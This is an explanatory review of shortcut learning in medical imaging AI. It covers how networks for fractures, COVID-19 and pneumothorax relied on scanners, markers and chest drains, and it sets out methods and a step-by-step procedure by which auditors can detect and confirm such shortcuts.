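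| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, urgency and other care-process data | 0.52 |

Once the two groups had the same background, the model could no longer distinguish them (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently been predicting fractures from the background. An auditor who matched patients only by age and sex would have missed this.

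However, the model's design made it likely to fail this test. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, fed it films shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and condensed its 2,048 learned features into the ten combinations that varied most from film to film. The model of scanner explained 59% of the variation in the largest of these. A thin fracture line would hardly be detectable after this processing, so the network had little but the background to use. The study shows that background alone can produce an AUC of 0.78, which is worrying, but it does not show that fracture models in general depend on background.

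Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a better hip fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both with random selection and after full matching. It was trained on about twice as many films, with a higher share of fractures, and examined a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel crop of the hip joint. The test was less strict, however, because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on. Still, the result shows auditors that matching can also provide evidence that a model does not rely on the matched variables.

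### Markers, image borders and positioning in COVID-19 films

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) were suspicious of how these groups had assembled their data. They rebuilt a typical training collection, Dataset I, and made another, Dataset II, that looked safer because all its radiographs came from the same region of Spain.

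| | Films with COVID-19 | Films without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

In both collections, every film with COVID-19 came from one source and every film without it came from another, so a network could score perfectly by recognising the source. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School. He points out that the usual corrections for a spurious correlation fail when the association is perfect, because no film in the collection breaks the pattern.

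The networks, which again used CheXNet's design, did very well on new films from the dataset they were trained on. Those trained on Dataset I lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on Dataset II. (This presumably means half of the AUC above 0.5, since halving the whole AUC would leave it no better than chance.) Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own dataset and poorly on the other, so the shared region had offered little protection.

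The researchers tested two explanations for the drop other than a shortcut. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler models generalised no better. The other was that the films from journals showed more obvious disease than those of ordinary patients who had tested positive, but the gap remained when the positive label in the Spanish films was restricted to cases where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

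The heat maps were made with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case films without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted side markers, arrows and other annotations on the journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places outside the lungs. In one film with COVID-19, only the diaphragm stood out.

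A heat map doesn't show what the network detected in the highlighted area, so the researchers also generated images. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images while another tries to tell the altered ones from real ones. The GAN learned to make a film without COVID-19 look as if it came from the group with COVID-19, and the reverse. Converting a film and then converting it back had to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The GAN made the lungs whiter to add COVID-19 and darker to remove it, which is medically sensible. It also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The diagnostic networks reliably assigned the altered films to the opposite class, so the GAN must have changed features that they used. But because it could change lungs, markers and borders together, this result doesn't show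 which of them mattered.

The researchers edited films by hand to make counterfactual images, versions of an image that differ in one feature, and checked whether the network's output changed. In one pair of films, they swapped the side markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without. For the patient without the disease, the network's raw output, before conversion to a score, rose by 13.85, enough to turn a score of 0.0001 into 0.99. For the patient with COVID-19, it fell by 5.63, enough to turn 0.99 into 0.26. Pasting anything into an image may affect a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the raw output for the patient with COVID-19 as much as the marker did. For the patient without it, the reported p-value implies that only four random patches raised the raw output more than the marker did.

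They did the same with the shoulders, which tended to sit at the upper border in films with COVID-19 and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a film without COVID-19 raised the sum by 6.57, again more than all but about four of 1,000 random patches did.

The edits are the best evidence in the study because they show that medically irrelevant changes moved the output. The edits don't show how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from markers and shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of it, because half the performance disappeared on outside films and part of the rest probably came from shortcuts that work there too, since patient positioning differed in a similar way in both datasets. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much each contributed. The point about positioning matters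 more for auditors, because an external test won't detect a shortcut that works in both datasets.

Published models had the same weakness. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three, including COVID-Net, which all had AUCs above 0.93 on the public COVIDx collection. Their performance dropped steeply on outside films, and on realistic hospital films they could not tell the classes apart. Grad-CAM maps commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue, whereas a radiologist would look for haze in both lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that COVIDx films with and without COVID-19 differed in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences. According to the Allen School, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether anyone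 used it for patient care.

Newer network designs have not solved the problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that network design had a limited effect on the results, while better data had a sizeable one. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compared several designs on four public collections, supports this for chest findings in general. The best designs had AUCs of 0.848 to 0.944 on films from the collection they were trained on, but every design did worse on the other collections. The largest drops, up to 0.411, were in the area under the precision-recall curve. That measure also falls when a disease is rarer in the new collection, so some of the drop may be due to lower prevalence rather than to the models.

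### Chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the drain shortcut by reviewing a network's errors. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces missed by a CheXNet-type network trained on NIH films had no chest drain, and then labelled the test films by whether they showed one. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Its pneumothorax predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there was not.

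In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall figure of 0.87 mostly describes patients whose physicians had already found and treated the collapse. A second reader would be most useful for patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can kill. A hospital that saw only the overall figure could easily have bought a product that performed worst on those patients.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison on NIH and CheXpert films and found that models performed better on films with drains in both datasets, for example 0.85 against 0.77. But a gap between subgroups doesn't quite prove a shortcut. Physicians tend to drain larger collapses, and the lung then re-expands, so films with drains may be easier or harder to read for reasons unrelated to the drain itself.

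The result also depends on the comparison films. The drain helps the software rank drained pneumothoraces higher when researchers compare them with all films that show no pneumothorax, but not when every comparison film also shows a drain. The figures of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues leave some doubt about which comparison they made. If they had used the same comparison films for pneumothoraces with and without drains, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, about 0.91 instead of 0.87.

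*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence because it varied the share of patients with chest drains. On CheXpert, networks detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other (p < 0.001). When the researchers chose test films so that men and women had drains equally often, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Much of the original difference was apparently due to how often each sex had a drain.

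### Drains and scanners in a vision-language model

In August 2026, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for the same shortcuts in MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained to match chest radiographs with medical text (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*). They froze its image network and attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on NIH films, and both pneumothorax and cardiomegaly on films from PadChest, a Spanish collection with Philips and Imaging Dynamics (IDC) scanners. The final probe had the following AUCs.

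| Task | All films | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH | 0.839 | Drain 0.840, no drain 0.812 |
| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | 0.905 | Philips 0.893, IDC 0.917 |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 0.875 | Philips 0.801, IDC 0.852 |

The gap between films with and without drains was only 0.028, compared with 0.17 in the 2019 study. The researchers still see signs of a drain shortcut in the probes' confidence, or how far a score is from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply near the end. In earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, small local features had produced a similar late rise. However, confidence near the end differed mainly between films with and without pneumothorax, and films with pneumothorax reached high confidence whether or not they showed a drain. A network that detected the collapsed lung itself would produce the same pattern.

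The small gap is also hard to interpret because of the drain labels. No physician or trained annotator had marked drains on the films without pneumothorax, so the researchers used labels from another network, which had marked 46% of these films as showing a drain. When they inspected five films, they found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. With these labels, the rule "a drain means pneumothorax" would have an AUC of only 0.59 on the test films. Errors of this size blur the difference between films with and without drains and would hide part of any shortcut. The study does not report the most informative comparison, which is between films with a pneumothorax but no drain and films with a drain but no pneumothorax. A model that relied on drains would tend to rank the second group above the first.

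The scanner results are more suspicious, although the researchers treat them as less important. For pneumothorax on PadChest, the AUC for all films was higher than for either manufacturer's films alone, the same pattern that revealed the hospital shortcut in the pneumonia study. Of the 82 test films with pneumothorax, 78 came from Philips scanners, which took only half of the other films. Predicting pneumothorax from the manufacturer alone would give an AUC of 0.73. The published counts also imply that the probe scored a Philips film with pneumothorax above a Philips film without it 80% of the time, but above an IDC film without it at least 94% of the time. So the probe seems to have given Philips films higher scores in general. With 82 cases this is far from certain, and the hospital may have used the Philips scanners for sicker patients, whose films are harder to tell from those with pneumothorax.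 Cardiomegaly, which was about equally common on both manufacturers' films, showed no such pattern.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Sourget and colleagues in which six models of this type, used without further training, all did better on films with drains. Vision-language models seem to have the same problem as the older classifiers, but the evidence is weaker. MedCLIP dates from 2022, and the tested version uses a convolutional image network. There are still no comparable tests of the large models that hospitals might buy today.

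### Features that no reader can see

Radiologists can see a drain or a side marker once someone points it out, but they cannot tell a patient's race from a film. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On images from outside hospitals, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT. The obvious explanations did not account for these results. Body mass index alone, for example, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered out either the fine detail or the coarse structure of the images, so no particular region or texture seems to be responsible.

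A heat map or edited image was unlikely to reveal this. The researchers found it by training a network to predict race directly, much as the pneumonia researchers had trained one to predict the hospital. The result shows that the images contain information about race, but not that any diagnostic model uses it. Achara and colleagues drew the same distinction for patient sex. Still, if physicians at a hospital have missed a disease more often in one group, a model could learn to repeat the pattern, and a radiologist looking at the film would have no way to notice.

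In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee radiographs whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knees show no trace of either, and the researchers traced the results to other characteristics of the patients and films that correlate with diet. The AUC for beer is not far below the pneumonia network's 0.750 at NIH, so a result in this range is poor evidence that a film shows what a model is meant to predict.

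### When a correlation counts as spurious

Some of these shortcuts are arguably not errors. Patients imaged with a portable scanner are sicker on average, so a model that uses this information will make better predictions than one that doesn't. DeGrave told the Allen School that a shortcut such as inferring a patient's age from the film and raising the COVID-19 score accordingly is "not wrong per se, but the association is unexpected and not transparent."

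Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang found that very few machine-learning papers use this definition. In their example, high tides and bright nights are spuriously correlated because both depend on the moon, but moonlight would still predict the tide fairly well, so the causal definition may not be the one that matters. It doesn't help much with chest drains either, because a pneumothorax causes both the visible lung edge and, through the physician who treats it, the drain. Relying on the drain is a problem because it appears only after someone has made the diagnosis.

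Badgeley and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the model is used. Information about the scanner can help software that makes the decision alone, but a radiologist already knows where the patient was scanned and will count that information twice. In the invented hospital with two scanners, 60% of patients on the portable one have pneumonia, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The rule "portable means pneumonia" raises an alarm for 80% of patients with the disease and 23% of those without, so an alarm appears to multiply the odds by 3.5. A physician who treats the alarm as new evidence arrives at odds of 5.25 to 1, or 84%. The correct figure is still 60%, because the physician already knew that the patient was on the portable scanner.

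Their own simulation suggests that double counting only slightly worsens the ranking of patients. Combining the image model with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. But the AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, and physicians need accurate probabilities to decide on treatment.

The argument for letting autonomous software use such features also has a weakness, because the features are informative only while the hospital's habits stay the same. If the hospital buys more portable scanners and uses them for everyone, the correlation disappears, and nothing in the model's output shows that it has. The drain problem is clearest in triage software that sorts films before anyone has read them, since the patients it most needs to find haven't been treated yet and so have no drain.

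An auditor can therefore ask whether the physician already has the information, and whether it will be available for the patients who depend on the software. By this standard, the drain is a shortcut in almost any diagnostic use. The portable scanner is a shortcut in software that advises a radiologist on a single film, but a hospital could legitimately use the same correlation to forecast how many beds its pneumonia patients will need next week.

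## Searching for a shortcut nobody has suspected

Auditors can test for a shortcut by covering a side marker or comparing films with and without a drain, but only if they already suspect the marker or the drain. With a new model, they often have no particular shortcut in mind, so researchers have tested whether explanations can reveal one to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Single heat maps have done poorly at this. Searches across thousands of images are more promising, but each kind of search misses certain shortcuts.

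### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows everything that a real model relies on, so researchers build one with a known shortcut. They add a tag to the training images of one class, train the model, and check that it relies on the tag. Then they produce explanations for the model and see whether the tag stands out.

Adebayo and colleagues did this with 12,282 hand radiographs, which networks sorted into five stages of bone development, and 5,778 knee radiographs, which networks graded for osteoarthritis. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand radiographs of children before puberty. In other versions, they used vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

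To confirm that a network relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues pasted it onto films that had no tag and that the network had not classified as pre-puberty. The spurious score is the share of these films that the network then reclassifies as pre-puberty. If it reclassifies 180 of 200 films, the score is 0.90. They counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score is simple and convincing, but only someone who knows about the tag can calculate it.

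They then made heat maps from faulty and clean networks with input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. The paper uses three measures, one of them in two versions. The figures are the ranges across the four methods for the tag.

| Measure | Maps compared | Hands | Knees |
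|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Faulty network on tagged films, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty against clean network, both on films without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 |
| False alarm | Faulty against clean network, both on tagged films | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 |
| False alarm, second version | Clean network on tagged films, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 |

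Higher values are better on the detection measure and worse on the others. The detection scores show that the maps usually marked the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. They did not do the same for the blurred background, where the similarity between the maps of hands and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the researchers knew where the blur was.

The cause-for-concern measure represents the case where an auditor sees only films without the tag. If the faulty network's maps look like a clean network's, nothing will alert the auditor. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, but their figures are less clear. They describe a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, and three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on hands. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, produced maps that looked much the same. The other methods' maps did differ,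 but an auditor has no clean copy of the model and so can't see the difference. Even with a clean copy, the difference might mean little, because Arun and colleagues found that maps can differ that much between two networks with different random starting weights.

### False alarms

The last row of the table matters most to an auditor who sees a coloured tag and wants to know whether the network relies on it. For input gradients on hands, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it ignored the tag. Integrated Gradients separated the two cases better, at 0.67 and 0.46. In a third task, which used photographs of dogs, the clean network's gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71).

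The similarity index may exaggerate the problem. An ideal map is blank except for a small tag, and a heat map may also be blank across the black background that fills much of a hand radiograph. The two can therefore score as similar even if they differ at the tag. The share of attribution that falls on the tag would be a better measure. Still, false alarms are to be expected, because gradient maps often respond to sharp edges and lettering has many of them.

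TCAV, which tests a model for a named concept, raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between faulty and clean networks, so the test would not have alerted an auditor to the tag.

When nobody has suspected a shortcut, researchers can use software to cut images into segments and then test each segment as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues tried this, but the software isolated the tag in its own segment in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

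### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either no explanation, SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median rating.

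| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would be unlikely to reject a product because its reviewers were undecided.

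The task was to identify dog breeds, and the participants were not clinicians, though about half had trained a machine-learning model before. Radiologists know what belongs on a film, so they might find a coloured tag more suspicious. But medical training may not help much, since most clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did not recognise a biased model from heat maps that highlighted the bones instead of the lungs.

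### Three artefacts on chest radiographs

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect cardiomegaly on CheXpert radiographs and added an artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the films with the disease. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that hid the bottom of the image. The test films contained the same artefact in the same proportion. As the proportion rose, so did the AUC, which came close to 1 when every film with cardiomegaly had the artefact, because the networks could rely on the artefact instead of the heart.

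They compared six methods: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, Gifsplanation (which generates counterfactual images) and Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is

CS = artefact pixels among the top 10% of attributed pixels / all artefact pixels

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. Random colouring would score about 0.1. A second measure was the correlation between the maps made with and without the artefact. The two maps should differ if the network relies on the artefact.

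SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP marked the tag very well, probably because the small tag fits inside one or a few of the superpixels that SHAP hides. It had trouble with the vertical lines, which only Attri-Net marked clearly enough for a person to see. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had learned a shortcut, which agrees with the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues reported. For an existing network, Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP over the other methods they tested.

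### How Attri-Net works

Attri-Net computes its map first and bases the diagnosis on it. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe the steps. For each finding c, a network called the generator takes the radiograph x and produces a map M_c(x) of changes that would make the finding disappear:

x̂ = x + M_c(x)

The generator learns this as part of a GAN, the technique DeGrave and colleagues used, so the altered images x̂ must look like real films without the finding. A penalty keeps the changes small. A film with cardiomegaly should therefore need large changes around the heart, and a film without it almost none.

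The software then averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 320 by 320 pixels gives 100 block values m, and the score is a weighted sum of them passed through the sigmoid function σ:

score = σ(Σ w_ij m_ij)

Multiplying each part of the map by its weight shows exactly how much that part contributed to the sum. With Grad-CAM, by contrast, someone has to work out afterwards what a trained network used. The design performed almost as well as a standard network on CheXpert, with an AUC of 0.873 compared with 0.875.

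For each finding, Attri-Net also learns two average maps, called class centres, one for films with the finding and one for films without it. An auditor can look at a few of these instead of thousands of individual maps. When the researchers put the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the films with cardiomegaly, it was legible in the average map for that finding, and 74.7% of the text's pixels were among the top 10%. Faint traces also appeared in the average map for oedema, although the researchers had added the text only to films with cardiomegaly. They suggest that the text helped to predict both conditions because the two often occur together.

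An average map works well for a tag that is always in the same place. A chest drain lies at a different angle in every patient, so its traces would probably blur into a patch over the lung. The generator is also a large neural network, and the map doesn't explain why the generator changed a particular area. A radiologist who sees colour over the lung edge still has to work out whether the generator removed a collapsed lung or a drain. The most practical limitation is that a hospital can't add Attri-Net to a product it has already bought, because Attri-Net is a different model.

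### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues calculated confounder sensitivity from the known position of the artefact, so their result should be compared with Adebayo and colleagues' detection measure, which was also fairly high. Sun and colleagues also tested a different set of methods, and the gradient-based ones did poorly in their study too.

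The researchers used only films on which adding the artefact reversed the prediction, up to 100 per test. This is reasonable for a test of explanation methods, because they know the artefact affected the prediction in those films. An auditor looking for an unsuspected shortcut can't select films this way. If a tag reverses the prediction in 60 of 1,000 films, a random sample of 20 will include about one of the 60 on average, and has a 29% chance of including none.

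The test also didn't require a person to notice the shortcut. On an image of 320 by 320 pixels, the top 10% is 10,240 pixels. A 400-pixel tag could lie entirely within that area, giving a perfect sensitivity of 1, but make up only about 4% of the marked pixels. Sun and colleagues plan tests with human readers, which they call the ultimate assessment. So far, their study shows that some maps contain evidence of a shortcut, and the study with 200 participants suggests that people tend to miss it.

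The cause-for-concern measure is too pessimistic in assuming that the auditor never sees an image with the shortcut, because a shortcut that greatly affects a model's accuracy is usually common. Most pneumothoraces in the NIH test set had a drain, so anyone who looked at a few heat maps would have seen drains. The difficulty was recognising that the drain was the reason for the prediction.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human observer with software. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, using images of simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested whether it could distinguish the remaining 30 of each. It often could, even when the images lacked the artefact, and often by using differences that people could not see. Explanations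 may therefore contain more information than an observer can use. But the classifier had learned from networks with the same artefact, and an auditor would have to suspect a particular shortcut before training such networks.

### Grouping the heat maps

An auditor who has thousands of maps can let software sort them. As Delzer and Bender point out, checking individual maps can't show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to look for patterns across a whole collection. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The method has four steps:

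1. Compute a relevance map for every image of interest, for example every film that the model reports as pneumonia.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link the maps in a graph, with stronger links between more similar maps, and divide the graph into groups that have strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. Decide how many groups to examine.

The last step uses the graph's eigenvalues, a list of numbers calculated from it. If the maps formed three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups have some links between them, so the software looks for a jump after the first few small values. If 900 of 1,000 maps colour the lungs and 100 colour the upper left corner, the auditor should get two groups and can look at one average map for each, without having thought of the corner beforehand.

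*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied the method to brain scans and averaged the maps in each group. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score for how clearly each class separates into groups, so an auditor with many classes to check can start with the most suspicious ones.

Clustering software that compares heat maps pixel by pixel groups them by location, so it can put a drain and a collapsed lung edge in the same group. Grouping images by the relevance of the network's learned features avoids part of this problem. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) used this method and could clearly pick out CheXpert films with a brightness artefact. Looking for individual learned features that behaved unusually did not reveal the artefact.

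The method is also better at finding rare shortcuts than common ones. In the same paper, a planted artefact in heart tracings was so dominant that predictions based on it looked normal. Similarly, if most pneumothorax predictions depend on a drain, the shortcut will be in the largest and most ordinary group, so an auditor should examine that group as carefully as the outliers.

### Letting software propose suspects

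Another approach is to start from a long list of features and look for any that seem out of place. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on chest radiographs. In their training set, 576 films had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 had neither. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups and had a language model score how spurious each one was, without access to any drain labels. The auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut, but the language model can flag only what it can recognise as non-medical. It might well flag a tube, but slight differences in image processing between two hospitals would be much harder to describe.

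*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model that takes both images and text. When the researchers had it tell normal from abnormal CheXpert films, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which was active on films with pacemaker wires and ECG leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut. That seems right for the leads, but a radiologist could reasonably say that a film with a pacemaker isn't normal. Whether a concept is a shortcut depends on the model's task, so software that ranks concepts can't determine which ones are shortcuts.

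### Finding groups with many errors

Subgroup discovery starts from the model's mistakes and doesn't need a heat map. *Domino* (2022) requires that the model do badly on a useful group, or slice, and that the images in it share something a person can understand. "Patients without chest drains" meets both requirements. Domino places images and phrases in a shared mathematical space, where images lie close to phrases that fit them. It searches that space for groups of images with many errors and uses nearby phrases to describe them.

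Suppose a test set has 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 with a drain and 200 without. The model misses 40 of those with a drain (5%) and 80 of those without (40%), a difference that can't be seen from its overall miss rate of 12%. Software that groups films by appearance could find the group without drains, even if drains weren't labelled. Someone must still work out that these films all lack a drain, and people are not good at noticing what is missing.

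In *Slicing Through Bias*, such a search led to a hypothesis. The groups with many errors had unusual proportions of chest drains, so the researchers suspected a drain shortcut. But the pattern they describe is the reverse of what such a shortcut would produce. A model that relies on drains should do worst on healthy lungs with a drain and collapsed lungs without one, yet drains were less common than average in the high-error groups without pneumothorax and more common in those with it. Their follow-up is more convincing, because the model's score for pneumothorax was consistently higher on films with drains, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

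A search for errors can find a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the test images. In the COVID-19 collections, the source of a film always matched the diagnosis, so no group would have stood out for its errors. Subgroup discovery is therefore most useful on images from outside the training hospitals, where the correlations are more likely not to hold. A group's high error rate can also come from wrong labels or from disease that is hard to see.

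### Comparing three models with OSCAR

In December 2025, Achara and colleagues published OSCAR, a method for detecting shortcuts that people may not be able to see, such as signs of a patient's sex. It compares the model under audit, called the test model, with two others. The baseline model learns to make the same diagnosis from a training set in which the disease is equally common in men and women. The attribute model learns to predict the patient's sex. If the test model relies on sex, the image regions that matter to it should resemble those that matter to the attribute model, even after accounting for the regions that matter to the baseline.

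1. Train the baseline and attribute models.
2. Make a heat map for every test image with each of the three models.
3. Divide the images into the same regions and rank the regions in each map by average attribution.
4. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Calculate how closely the rankings of the test and attribute models agree after removing what both share with the baseline.
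6. Map how much each region contributes to that agreement.

Step 5 uses a partial correlation. With r for the ordinary correlation between two rankings and T, A and B for the test, attribute and baseline models, it is

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Suppose r_TA is 0.8, r_TB is 0.6 and r_AB is 0.5. The shared resemblance to the baseline accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of r_TA, which leaves 0.5. Dividing this by 0.69 gives a partial correlation of 0.72. If r_TA were only 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0 and there would be no sign of a shortcut.

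For the chest experiment, the researchers trained the test model to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 CheXpert films. Women were the subjects of 4,975 of the 5,000 films with effusion, and men were the subjects of 4,975 of the 5,000 without it. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for the ResNet50 network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how they divided the image. The correlation fell towards zero as they made the training set more balanced, which is the best evidence that the measure responds to the shortcut.

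The paper also gives p-values from shuffling the regions at random, but this method can make a chance agreement look significant because it treats neighbouring regions as independent. The researchers divided each film into at least 64 regions, while a Grad-CAM map from these networks has at most 49 cells, so neighbouring regions automatically get similar values.

On chest films, the regions that contributed to the agreement were spread over much of the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be partly responsible, but acknowledge that the model may have used something else. Such a diffuse map gives a radiologist little to inspect. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions helped little. For ResNet50, accuracy in the worst-performing of the four groups formed by sex and effusion rose from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for InceptionV3 it fell slightly.

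An auditor could have found this shortcut more easily by comparing accuracy between men and women, since 25.9% in one group would be alarming enough. To use OSCAR, the auditor must name an attribute and have it recorded for enough patients to train two more models, and those records already allow the direct comparison. OSCAR adds information about where in the image the shortcut may be, provided the films are roughly aligned.

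OSCAR can't search for a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but an auditor could run it, or the simpler comparison, for every variable a hospital records, including scanner, department and urgency. This can lead the auditor to features that no record mentions. At Mount Sinai, for example, a comparison by department could have led researchers to the inverted brightness of the emergency department's films.

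## Confirming a shortcut and correcting the model

Grouping heat maps or comparing models gives an auditor a list of suspected shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on any of them. To confirm one, the auditor has to change only that feature of the film and see whether the output changes. If it does, the developer can try to correct the model. The auditor then has to repeat the tests, because the correction may have failed or pushed the model towards another shortcut.

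### The audit in order

1. List the suspects. Tabulate how common the disease is for each scanner, department, patient position and treatment device on record. Add anything that heat maps repeatedly colour outside the relevant anatomy.
2. Compare subgroups. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUC with and without each suspect, and look most closely at patients who break the pattern, such as those with a collapsed lung but no drain.
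3. Test externally, preferably at a hospital where the suspect and the disease don't go together in the same way.
4. Hide or edit the suspect feature and run the model again.
5. Run a control edit: make a change of the same size that should not matter.
6. Correct the model.
7. Repeat every test, on films that played no part in the correction.

The first three steps need only hospital records and the model's outputs, so a hospital can do them on a product it has already bought. These steps can't confirm a shortcut, because a gap between subgroups or hospitals can have other causes. Steps 4 and 5 require software that accepts altered images, and usually only the developer can do step 6.

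Suppose an auditor suspects that a pneumonia model relies on a side marker that one hospital uses on its wards. The auditor takes 200 films without the marker that the model scored as negative, and pastes the marker into the usual corner. The model then scores 130 of them (65%) as positive. When the auditor instead pastes a neutral patch of the same size into the same corner of the original films, only 10 (5%) turn positive. The share of predictions reversed is therefore 60 percentage points higher with the marker than with the patch (95% confidence interval roughly 53 to 67).

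This shows that, on these films, the marker changes the model's output far more than the neutral patch does. The patient's illness can't explain the difference, because the lungs are identical before and after the edit. A subgroup comparison can't rule out illness as conclusively.

This result doesn't prove that the model ignores the lungs, or that the marker accounts for much of its accuracy. If only 3% of the hospital's films carry the marker, removing the shortcut might barely change the AUC. The result also doesn't show that the model's existing alarms depended on the marker. To test that, the auditor has to do the reverse and fill in the marker on films that really carry it and that the model called positive. If this turned 24 of 200 predictions negative, and filling in an equal area elsewhere turned 8 negative, the marker would be enough to trigger an alarm on most films but necessary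 for few of the model's existing alarms.

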